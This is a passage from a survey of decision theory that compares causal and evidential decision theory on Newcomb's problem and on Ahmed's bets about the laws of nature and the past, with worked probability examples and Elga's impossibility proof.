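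The first two steps resemble the tickle defence and face the same objection, that people don't always know their own motives. Fernandes replies that a desire can be part of someone's evidence even if they overlook what it shows. This standard is demanding, and she recognises that it could make nearly all deliberation improper, since our desires are also evidence about what we will decide. She answers that people reflect on their desires, so a desire that reveals something about the past often doesn't settle what they will do.

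### A forecast that follows the deliberation

In the model that includes the disposition, Fernandes's argument works if you can tell how you are disposed, because your act then gives you no further evidence about the forecast. But a predictor may know things about you that you can't observe. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern mentions a predictor who considers both your inclination and whether you will follow through on it. Noticing your inclination then reveals only part of the forecast, and your decision is evidence about the rest.

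If a predictor has modelled your whole deliberation, her model already includes any change of mind or last-minute argument for taking both boxes. No state you could observe before deciding would give you all the information about her forecast that your decision gives you.

Fernandes accepts that her argument fails for an infallible predictor, because the agent's decision is then evidence about the past even if she deliberates properly. Fernandes sets these cases aside as unrealistic, since she wants to explain ordinary causation. She also thinks it plausible that they involve backward causation, as Price has suggested. Her argument therefore doesn't support two-boxing against such a predictor. On her definition of a cause, deciding to take one box would help to cause yesterday's forecast.

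These cases are less far-fetched for a computer program, which someone can copy and run in advance. A program that knows its own code might try to predict itself. It can't do this by fully simulating itself before each decision, because each simulation would have to run another, without end. If it finds a shortcut and proves what it will do, its evidence settles its choice, and by Fernandes's standard it has nothing left to deliberate about. But it can also know that its output will match the copy's without knowing what either output will be. Its choice is then open in the sense Fernandes requires and is also conclusive evidence about the forecast.

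Someone might deny that this is a real choice, since the result is already fixed. Stern replies, drawing on the philosopher Michael Dummett, that you can deliberate about whether to do something in five minutes even though it is already either true or false that you will do it. The agent facing a perfect predictor doesn't know which act the past has settled, and she rules out possibilities by deciding.

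### What an act brings about and what it indicates

Joyce (2009), in *Causal reasoning and backtracking*, shows how to separate two kinds of evidence a cause can provide. He imagines meeting Jacob, who is cramming for an exam. Cramming helps a little, but it is also a sign that Jacob didn't study earlier, so seeing him cram should make us less confident that he will pass.

Joyce gives no figures, so suppose that half of students have prepared. Of these, 20 percent cram, compared with 80 percent of the others. Their chances of passing are:

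| | Crams | Doesn't cram |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared | 90% | 80% |
| Unprepared | 40% | 30% |

Overall, 60 percent of students pass. Of those who cram, 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50 percent pass, so learning that Jacob crams lowers his chance of passing by 10 points.

To isolate the cause-to-effect part, Joyce keeps the probabilities of the act's causes as they were. With half of students prepared, the chance of passing under do(cram) is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65 percent, and without cramming it is 55 percent. For an effect e and a cause c, the two parts are

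F(e, c) = P(e | do(c)) − Σ P(c′) · P(e | do(c′))

B(e, c) = P(e | c) − P(e) − F(e, c),

where the sum runs over the alternatives c′, here cramming and not cramming. Half of all students cram, so the sum is 60 percent. F is therefore +5 points, and the backtracking part, B, is −10 − 5 = −15 points. Cramming raises Jacob's chance by 5 points as a cause and lowers it by 15 as a sign.

We can split the expected winnings in the Newcomb model in the same way. They are $500,500 before you choose and $941,000 if you take one box, a gain of $440,500. The cause-to-effect part of this gain is −$500, because you give up $1,000 that you had an even chance of taking. The backtracking part is +$441,000, which comes entirely from the evidence your choice gives about the forecast.

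One-boxers and two-boxers can agree on both figures, and an agent can calculate both before choosing. Under EDT she should act on their sum, and under CDT on the first alone. Joyce's paper is about inference and doesn't address whether the sum or the first figure should guide a choice.

It does show that she can reason as if her choice had no causes without believing that it has none. Joyce treats do(c) as a kind of supposition in which we view an event only as a cause and ignore what it is evidence for. We can do this even if we think the event could only have happened in ways that would reveal its history. So a two-boxer who sets aside the causes of her choice isn't making a factual mistake. The one-boxer has to object that she is ignoring evidence that matters.

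### Probabilities for one's own acts

To calculate F for her own act, an agent needs P(c′), the probability that she will take each option. Some philosophers deny that she can have such probabilities while she deliberates. Isaac Levi's slogan was that "deliberation crowds out prediction". If you think there is a 45 percent chance that you will decide to smoke, you seem to be forecasting your choice when you should be making it. A related argument is that the odds you accept on a bet, which normally show how confident you are, don't measure your confidence about your own choice. If someone offers you a generous bet that you will take one box, you can accept it and then take one box, whatever you expected to do before the offer.

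The main argument on the other side is that you need probabilities for your own acts to form beliefs about other things. In the case where Death has perfectly predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo, the probability that he is in Damascus equals the probability that you will stay there. If you are 90 percent sure that you will go to Aleppo, CDT values going at $100 and staying at $900. You can't calculate either figure without a probability for your own act. The figures change as you become more inclined to stay, and Melissa Fusco has used such shifts to defend CDT. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever you expect to do.

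The second argument seems stronger. Levi's worry is convincing when the agent is certain what she will do, a case Fernandes's conditions also exclude. But an agent who is 45 percent confident that she will choose an option still has something to decide. The betting argument shows that such probabilities are hard to measure, but it doesn't show that nobody has them.

These probabilities are also a problem for Glymour and Meek's proposal. Schwarz, developing a point of Stern's, supposes that your decision to smoke is an intervention and that smoking doesn't cause cancer. You consider two hypotheses equally likely. On one, you have a 0.9 chance of deciding to smoke and, independently, a 0.9 chance of cancer. On the other, both chances are 0.1. Deciding to smoke makes the first hypothesis 90 percent likely, so your probability of cancer rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. So even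 a decision that has no causes in the model can be evidence about something it doesn't affect.

In another example, from Stern, a pregnant woman learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight, which could be due to smoking or to a more dangerous genetic condition. Deciding to smoke would then be good news, because it would make the genetic condition less likely, even though smoking can't change the baby's genes.

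Stern argues that we can solve both problems by requiring that all options have the same chance just before a genuine choice. In Schwarz's example, both hypotheses would then have to assign a chance of 0.5 to deciding to smoke. The decision would no longer be evidence for either hypothesis, so the probability of cancer would stay at 0.5.

Stern finds this view attractive but doesn't claim to have established it. The requirement is strict, since people's habits and character usually make one option more likely before they choose. By this standard, a smoker with a 90 percent chance of deciding to light up isn't making a genuine choice, and neither is a program whose code already determines which box it will take.

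## Bets on the laws and on the past

Someone who believes in determinism can usually make a choice without settling whether a different choice would have meant a broken law of nature or a different past. Arif Ahmed (2013, 2014) describes choices where the question matters, because the agent's winnings depend on the laws or on the distant past. He argues that CDT gives terrible advice about these choices and EDT gives good advice. The cases test any reading of counterfactuals that is supposed to guide choice, because someone can offer us a bet on anything the reading allows to vary with our choices.

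### A bet that no law is broken

Gallow adapts Ahmed's cases so that the agent has no doubts. You are certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever breaks them. You must take one of two bets:

| | No law is broken | A law is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

You are certain that taking bet A will pay $10 and taking bet B will pay $1, so bet A seems obviously right. But suppose you use Gibbard and Harper's formula with Lewis's account of counterfactuals, on which a small miracle would have occurred if you had chosen differently.

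1. If you are going to take bet A, it will pay $10. Had you taken bet B instead, there would have been a miracle, so bet B would have paid $11.
2. If you are going to take bet B, it will pay $1. Had you taken bet A instead, there would have been a miracle, so bet A would have paid nothing.
3. Let p be your probability that you will take bet A. Then U(bet A) = 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p, and U(bet B) = 11p + 1(1 − p) = 10p + 1.

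Bet B comes out $1 better whatever p is. CDT therefore recommends a bet that you are certain will pay $9 less.

The problem arises even when the agent is confident but not certain that some particular deterministic laws hold, as in Ahmed's own version, where she can win a dollar by betting either for or against them. McNamara points out that whenever she bets on the laws and wins, Lewis's theory implies that she would also have won by betting against them. Betting against them therefore seems at least as good, even though she thinks they are almost certainly true.

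### A bet on how the universe began

The next case has the same payoffs, but you are betting on how the universe began. You are certain that it began in a particular state, c. Bet A pays $10 if it did and nothing otherwise, and bet B pays $1 if it did and $11 otherwise.

Lewis's reading handles this case well. The universe would have begun in the same state whatever you did, so bet B would have paid only $1. Dorr's reading fails. On that reading, if you had chosen differently, the laws would still have held and the universe would have begun slightly differently. If we repeat the three steps above with "the universe would have begun differently" in place of "there would have been a miracle", we again conclude that bet B is $1 better. Anyone who holds the laws fixed and backtracks more freely, as Horgan does, gets the same result.

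Gallow credits Dorr with observing that if the bet describes c as "whatever state the universe actually began in", bet A pays $10 in every possible world. The bet causes trouble only if you are certain of its description of c and that description would have been false had a few particles started elsewhere. Dorr doubts that we should trust our judgments about such a strange situation, which is a reasonable reply to this version of the bet.

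### Betting on your own arm

Another of Ahmed's cases requires less detailed knowledge. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* discusses a version in which you are certain of determinism and can either raise your arm or keep it down. Your winnings depend on whether the state of the universe yesterday at noon, together with the laws of the actual world, guarantees that you keep your arm down.

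| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

If you keep your arm down, the claim is true and you win $1, but if you raise it, the claim is false and you lose $1, so you should keep it down. Kment compares raising it to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

But on Lewis's reading, yesterday would have been the same whatever you did. "The laws of the actual world" also refers to our laws, even when we imagine a world where a miracle breaks them. So whether the claim is true doesn't depend on your choice, and raising your arm seems to pay $9 more in each column.

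Dorr's reading gives the right answer, because yesterday would have been slightly different if you had raised your arm. However, Kment shows that a small change in wording reverses the result. The new claim is that the laws of nature, together with the *actual* state of the universe at noon yesterday, guarantee that you keep your arm down. On Dorr's reading, the laws would have been the same whatever you did, and the claim would still have been about the actual state. It again seems $9 better to raise your arm, although doing so still always loses a dollar.

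### Elga's proof

These cases rule out theories one at a time, so they leave open whether some reading handles all of them. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that a large family of theories can't give the answers he wants as a defender of CDT.

He calls these theories suppositional. Each has a rule that takes the agent's probabilities, P, and returns new probabilities, P_A, on the supposition that she does A. The value of A is its expected payoff under P_A. The rule can be almost anything, as long as P_A gives A a probability of 1. EDT is suppositional, and so are Gibbard and Harper's and Lewis's versions of CDT.

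Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold without exception, and suppose you think D is more likely than not. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand now. You are certain that you can't causally influence D or H. Elga considers two problems in which you have the same options and the same probabilities:

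- In the law bet, you get 1 if you raise your hand and D is true, or if you keep it down and D is false. Otherwise you get nothing.
- In the Newcomb problem, you get M if H is true, whatever you do, and you get a further T if you keep your hand down.

It seems right to raise your hand in the law bet, since D is probably true. But someone who takes both boxes in the usual Newcomb problem should also keep their hand down in the bet on the past. Whether H is true was settled in 1900, and keeping their hand down gets them T either way.

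We can write the probabilities that the rule produces as follows. The letters a to f stand for numbers between 0 and 1.

| Supposing that you | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros follow from the definition of H. If D is true and you raise your hand, then the state of the world in 1900 must have led to your raising it, so H is true. If D is true and you keep your hand down, H is false. The entries in each row add up to 1.

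1. In the law bet, raising your hand wins with probability a, and keeping it down wins with probability d + f. For raising it to be better, we need d + f < a.
2. In the Newcomb problem, raising your hand is worth M(a + b), and keeping it down is worth Md + T. For keeping it down to be better, we need M(a + b) < Md + T, or a + b − d < T/M.
3. Keeping it down is supposed to be better for all positive values of M and T, and T/M can be as small as we like. So a + b − d can't be above 0, which means that a ≤ d − b.
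4. Combining steps 1 and 3 gives d + f < d − b, so f + b < 0.

No suppositional theory gives both answers, because two probabilities can't add up to less than zero. To bet sensibly on D, you have to treat it as likely enough both on the supposition that you raise your hand and on the supposition that you don't. But if D is true, H is true when you raise your hand and false when you don't. H therefore has to be more likely on the supposition that you raise your hand, and if M is large enough, this makes raising your hand worthwhile in the Newcomb problem.

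Elga also shows that the rule can't leave both P(D) and P(H) unchanged. If it did, a and e would both equal P(D), while a + b and d would both equal P(H). The second row would then give 2a + b + f = 1, so P(D) could be at most one half. But you started by thinking D was more likely than not.

The proof is consistent with betting sensibly on the laws and taking both boxes against an ordinary predictor. On Dorr's reading, you should raise your hand in both of Elga's problems, but you should still take both boxes when the predictor could have been wrong without any law being broken. The reading does give up two-boxing in an unusual problem where the prize depends on the microscopic past. Elga accepts several ways out as reasonable, including theories that aren't suppositional, but as a causal decision theorist he wishes he didn't have to choose.

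### Gallow: keep both and give up closure

Gallow wants CDT to recommend bet A in both of his cases. This requires that, if you had chosen differently, no law would have been broken and the universe would have begun in the same way. He gets both results by evaluating each counterfactual in a causal model, but he needs a reason to leave out any arrow from your choice to the laws or to the initial conditions.

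By his test, one variable influences another only if the value of the first settles the value of the second in every world not too different from ours. For example, if Jesus hadn't been born, the Defenestration of Prague wouldn't have happened. But Jesus's birth didn't settle that it would happen, because small differences in how he was born could have led to a very different history.

Similarly, taking bet A doesn't settle whether there is a miracle. The actual world has no miracle, but on Lewis's standard of similarity, some nearby worlds where you also take bet A do. So there is no arrow from your choice to miracles. When we set your choice to bet B, there is still no miracle, and bet B pays $1. The same reasoning applies to the initial conditions on Dorr's standard.

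Closure would let us combine the two results and conclude that you would still have taken bet A, which is absurd. Gallow blocks this step by requiring that the variables in a model be distinct, so that every combination of their values is possible. If no law is broken and the universe began in state c, determinism leaves only one choice you could make, so no correct model can include your choice, the laws and the initial conditions together.

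This requirement has an independent justification. A model of a die shouldn't treat "it lands high" and "it lands odd" as separate variables. If it did, we would have to accept either that the die would still have landed odd if it hadn't landed high, or that it would still have landed high if it hadn't landed odd.

The problem appears when a single bet covers both the laws and the past. Suppose bet A pays $10 if no law is broken *and* the universe began in state c, and nothing otherwise, while bet B pays $1 or $11 as before. Gallow's theory doesn't determine what would have happened if you had chosen differently. He thinks it is unclear which bet you should take, because the combined claim may be within your control even if neither part is. He compares it to a coin that you could have tossed but didn't. You can't control whether it fails to land heads, or whether it fails to land tails, but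 you can control whether it lands neither heads nor tails, since you can leave it untossed.

The coin example shows that you can have more control over a combination than over its parts. But you are certain of both parts of the claim, so you are certain that bet A will pay $10 and bet B will pay $1. It is hard to see why that certainty should decide the two separate bets but not the combined one.

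### McNamara: let the decision pick the question

McNamara keeps Gibbard and Harper's formula but lets the decision determine which facts we hold fixed. Each decision raises a question about the causal background, such as how much money is in the opaque box. When we imagine a different act, we hold the answer fixed. Each possible answer must be causally independent of the agent's choice and compatible with every option.

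Ahmed's law bet is about whether the laws L are true. If they are, they would still have been true had you chosen differently, so you should bet on them. In Newcomb's problem, we hold the contents of the opaque box fixed, so you should take both boxes.

The arm bet is harder. McNamara's version has the same payoffs, but you are only almost certain of L. Let H now be a proposition about the distant past which, together with L, determines that you keep your arm down. If H is false, L determines that you raise it. We could ask whether H is true, and raising your arm would then pay $9 more in each column. But we could also divide up the possibilities like this:

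| | L | H, not L | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | lose $1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep it down | win $1 | win $1 | lose $10 |

Raising your arm is no longer better in every column. We can't hold fixed the answers to both questions, because H and L together allow only one of the acts. McNamara's solution is to hold fixed only what the two questions have in common, and here they have nothing in common.

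The closest world is then indeterminate, so McNamara averages over every way of ranking the worlds. We can picture this as drawing worlds at random, weighted by their probability, until we find one where you raise your arm. The chance that you lose $1 in that world is the probability of losing $1 given that you raise your arm. The formula therefore gives the same values as EDT, about −$1 for raising your arm and $1 for keeping it down.

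So one formula recommends two boxes in Newcomb's problem and also avoids the losing bet. The difficulty is justifying the choice of question. Someone might ask why we can't, like Horgan, hold fixed whether the predictor is right. McNamara answers that whether the predictor is right isn't causally independent of your choice, and that holding it fixed calls for a backtracking reading. That is a good answer for a defender of CDT, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that only causal independence matters. Elga mentions this general approach as worth exploring, but warns that it may be unclear what to hold fixed when one decision combines features of both bets.

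### Hedden: counterfactuals without causation

Brian Hedden (2023) concludes from a similar case that we should separate counterfactual decision theory from causal decision theory and prefer the counterfactual one. In McNamara's adaptation of his case, the payoffs are the same as in the arm bet, but the claim is only that the past and the laws, whatever they are, determine that you keep your arm down.

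Hedden argues that the past and the laws are both beyond your causal control. Raising your arm pays more whether or not they determine that you keep it down, so a theory that looks only at what you can cause should recommend raising it. But you can't win by raising your arm, because if you raise it, they didn't determine that you keep it down. We can instead ask what would have happened if you had raised your arm. You would clearly have lost $1, because the past and the laws wouldn't have determined that you kept it down.

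Kment gives a different example in which you can cause a good result without making a difference to whether it happens. You can press a button that will improve the world. If you don't, Mary will certainly press hers later, with the same result. Pressing yours would cause the improvement, but you have no reason to press it if you care only about whether the world improves.

McNamara doubts that any version of CDT recommends raising your arm in Hedden's case. Lewis's version may give no answer, because if a dependency hypothesis includes everything your choice doesn't cause, it includes the whole past and all the laws, which under determinism rule out one of the two acts. McNamara's own theory recommends keeping your arm down, because neither the truth nor the falsity of the claim is compatible with both acts.

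In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow disputes Hedden's labels. The earliest versions of CDT used counterfactuals and hardly mentioned causation, so on this view Hedden is defending a form of CDT. That seems right about the history, but it doesn't settle which counterfactuals to use, and the earlier bets show that both Lewis's and Dorr's can lead us to choose badly.

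### Kment: a mixture of CDT and EDT

Kment thinks it is a mistake to imagine changing facts that our decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. If you are certain of such a fact, you should stay certain of it whichever act you are evaluating. Doing otherwise is "a form of wishful thinking".

If the unaffected facts leave all your options open, Kment says you should defer to an imaginary version of yourself who knows all these facts. In Newcomb's problem, that person would know what is in the opaque box and would take both boxes, as CDT recommends.

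Now suppose the unaffected facts determine what you do, so only one act is compatible with them, but you don't know which. Kment says you should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is the compatible one. That means assuming you will do it, so you are following EDT. This gives the right answer in all the bets above.

If you aren't sure whether the unaffected facts determine your act, you take a weighted average of the two evaluations, with weights that depend on how likely you think each case is. The cost for a two-boxer is considerable. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and that the case where your act is determined gets the same weight, w, for both options. Taking one box gains $979,000 in that case and loses $1,000 in the other, so it is better on average when

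979,000w > 1,000(1 − w),

which is true when w is above about 0.001. Someone who gives determinism even a small chance may therefore have to take one box. Kment accepts that the theory disagrees with CDT about some Newcomb problems and rejects the rule that you should always choose an act that does better however the unaffected facts turn out.

### Sandgren and Williamson: ignore what the laws rule out

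Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, make a smaller change to CDT. They accept Lewis's counterfactuals but say that some true ones are irrelevant to choice.

In their example, Simone is 99 percent confident of a proposition H about the past. If she bets on H, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false. But she knows that H, together with the laws of nature, determines that she won't bet. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the bet is worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, although she can win only if a law of nature is broken.

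Sandgren and Williamson's method has three steps:

1. For each act, cross out any outcome that the agent knows would require a broken law.
2. Rescale the probabilities of the remaining states so that they add up to 1.
3. Calculate the expected value as CDT normally would.

For betting, the first step rules out the outcome in which Simone wins the car, leaving only the state where H is false. Betting is therefore worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0, so she should refuse. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, you don't know that any particular outcome would require a broken law, so the first step rules nothing out and you should take both boxes.

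Elga notes that Sandgren and Williamson don't intend the method to handle bets on the laws by itself, and they combine it with other proposals for those cases. The method can also make a tiny difference in the predictor's reliability matter a great deal. If you know that the laws guarantee a correct forecast, you have to cross out both outcomes where the forecast is wrong. That leaves $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two, so you take one box. But if the laws allow the predictor to err, however unlikely that is, you take both.

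### Fusco: the probabilities don't stay the same

Elga's proof uses the same probabilities in both of his problems. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, objects that learning what you can win may change how likely you think you are to choose each act, so your probabilities in the two problems may differ by the time you act.

The standard example of this kind of change is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced. As before, you are practically certain that Death has foreseen which city you will go to. If surviving is worth 10, dying is worth 0 and r is your probability of going to Aleppo, then

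U(Aleppo) = 10(1 − r) and U(Damascus) = 10r.

Suppose r starts at 0.4. Aleppo is worth 6 and Damascus 4, so you set out for Aleppo. As you walk, you become more confident that you will get there, and so more confident that Death will be there too. Once r passes one half, Damascus looks better. Whichever city you reach, you will believe you should have gone to the other.

In other problems, the more inclined you are to do something, the more you can expect to gain by doing it. Suppose you live in Hoboken, New Jersey, and think there is a 75 percent chance that you will stay there tonight and a 25 percent chance that you will take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. Staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50, and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. According to a theory of Brian Skyrms's, you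 raise the probability of the better act, recalculate and repeat, so you end up certain that you will stay.

Suppose instead that the predictor put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay, and that $5 is waiting in Secaucus in any case. This is a Newcomb problem, and going gets you $5 more whatever she predicted. You start with the same probabilities but end up certain that you will go.

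Fusco treats the laws of nature as a predictor. In Elga's law bet, you can become confident that you will raise your hand, and therefore that H is true. In Elga's Newcomb problem, you become confident that you will keep your hand down, and therefore that H is false. Elga's proof shows that no single set of probabilities supports both choices, but Fusco says you don't need one.

Someone could answer by making you face both problems at once, but then the payoffs add up and the decision changes. If the law bet pays $2,000 and you get $1,000 for keeping your hand down, keeping it down is no longer better in every case, so CDT isn't committed to recommending it.

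This is a good reply to the proof as Elga states it, but it doesn't solve the original problem. With Lewis's counterfactuals, bet B is $1 better in Gallow's law bet however likely you are to choose it, so changing those probabilities won't help. Elga's other result, that D and H can't both keep their probabilities, also concerns a single set of probabilities. Fusco declines to say whether the laws or the past would have been different if you had acted otherwise, but the value of a bet on the laws seems to depend on that.

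### Joyce: not a real decision

In a 2016 review of Ahmed's book, James Joyce argued that CDT doesn't need to handle these cases in the usual way. As Fusco explains his view, if D is true, the laws and the past already make one of your apparent options impossible, although you don't know which, so there is nothing to decide. On this view, you should consider only what would happen if D were false, and in that case CDT's usual reasoning works.

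Elga's table shows why someone might say this. In each column where D is true, one of the two acts has probability zero, so we can't compare the acts while holding that column fixed. This is a good reason to doubt that the usual argument for two-boxing applies to a bet on the past.

But calling the problem unreal doesn't remove the need to take a bet in Gallow's cases, where you are certain of determinism and so have no other columns to consider. Fusco has some sympathy with Joyce but points out that even if one act is impossible, you can choose which one you come to believe is impossible.

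### Do the bets favour EDT?

This table shows what each approach recommends. It assumes that in Lewis's imagined worlds, some deterministic laws still hold after the miracle.

| | Bet on no broken law | Bet on the initial state | Arm bet, actual laws | Arm bet, actual state | Ordinary Newcomb problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's counterfactuals | B | A | Raise | Keep down | Two boxes |
| Dorr's counterfactuals | A | B | Keep down | Raise | Two boxes |
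| Horgan's backtracking, keeping the laws | A | B | Keep down | Raise | One box |
| EDT | A | A | Keep down | Keep down | One box |

Only EDT avoids the worse bet every time, because an EDT agent who is certain of a fact stays certain of it when she conditions on either act. Backtracking further doesn't help, since a backtracker who is certain of some fact about the past may still suppose that it would have been different.

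This is evidence for EDT, but weaker than it may look from the table. In all these bets, you are certain how much each act will pay, so a simple rule is enough: never choose an act that you are certain will pay less than another. The rule doesn't apply when the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, so a two-boxer can accept the rule and still take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem.

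It does apply if you are certain the predictor is right, because you are then certain to get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. A two-boxer who keeps her arm down because raising it is sure to lose has to explain why she doesn't reason the same way about the boxes. Elga argues from the same similarity in the opposite direction. He thinks the case for two-boxing applies equally well to a bet on the past.

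The rule also implies that the homeowner with a possible termite problem should pay when she receives the predictor's letter, because she is then certain that she will lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. EDT has the same implication, but defenders of both CDT and FDT reject it. Anyone who would refuse to pay needs a reason for keeping their arm down that isn't also a reason to pay.
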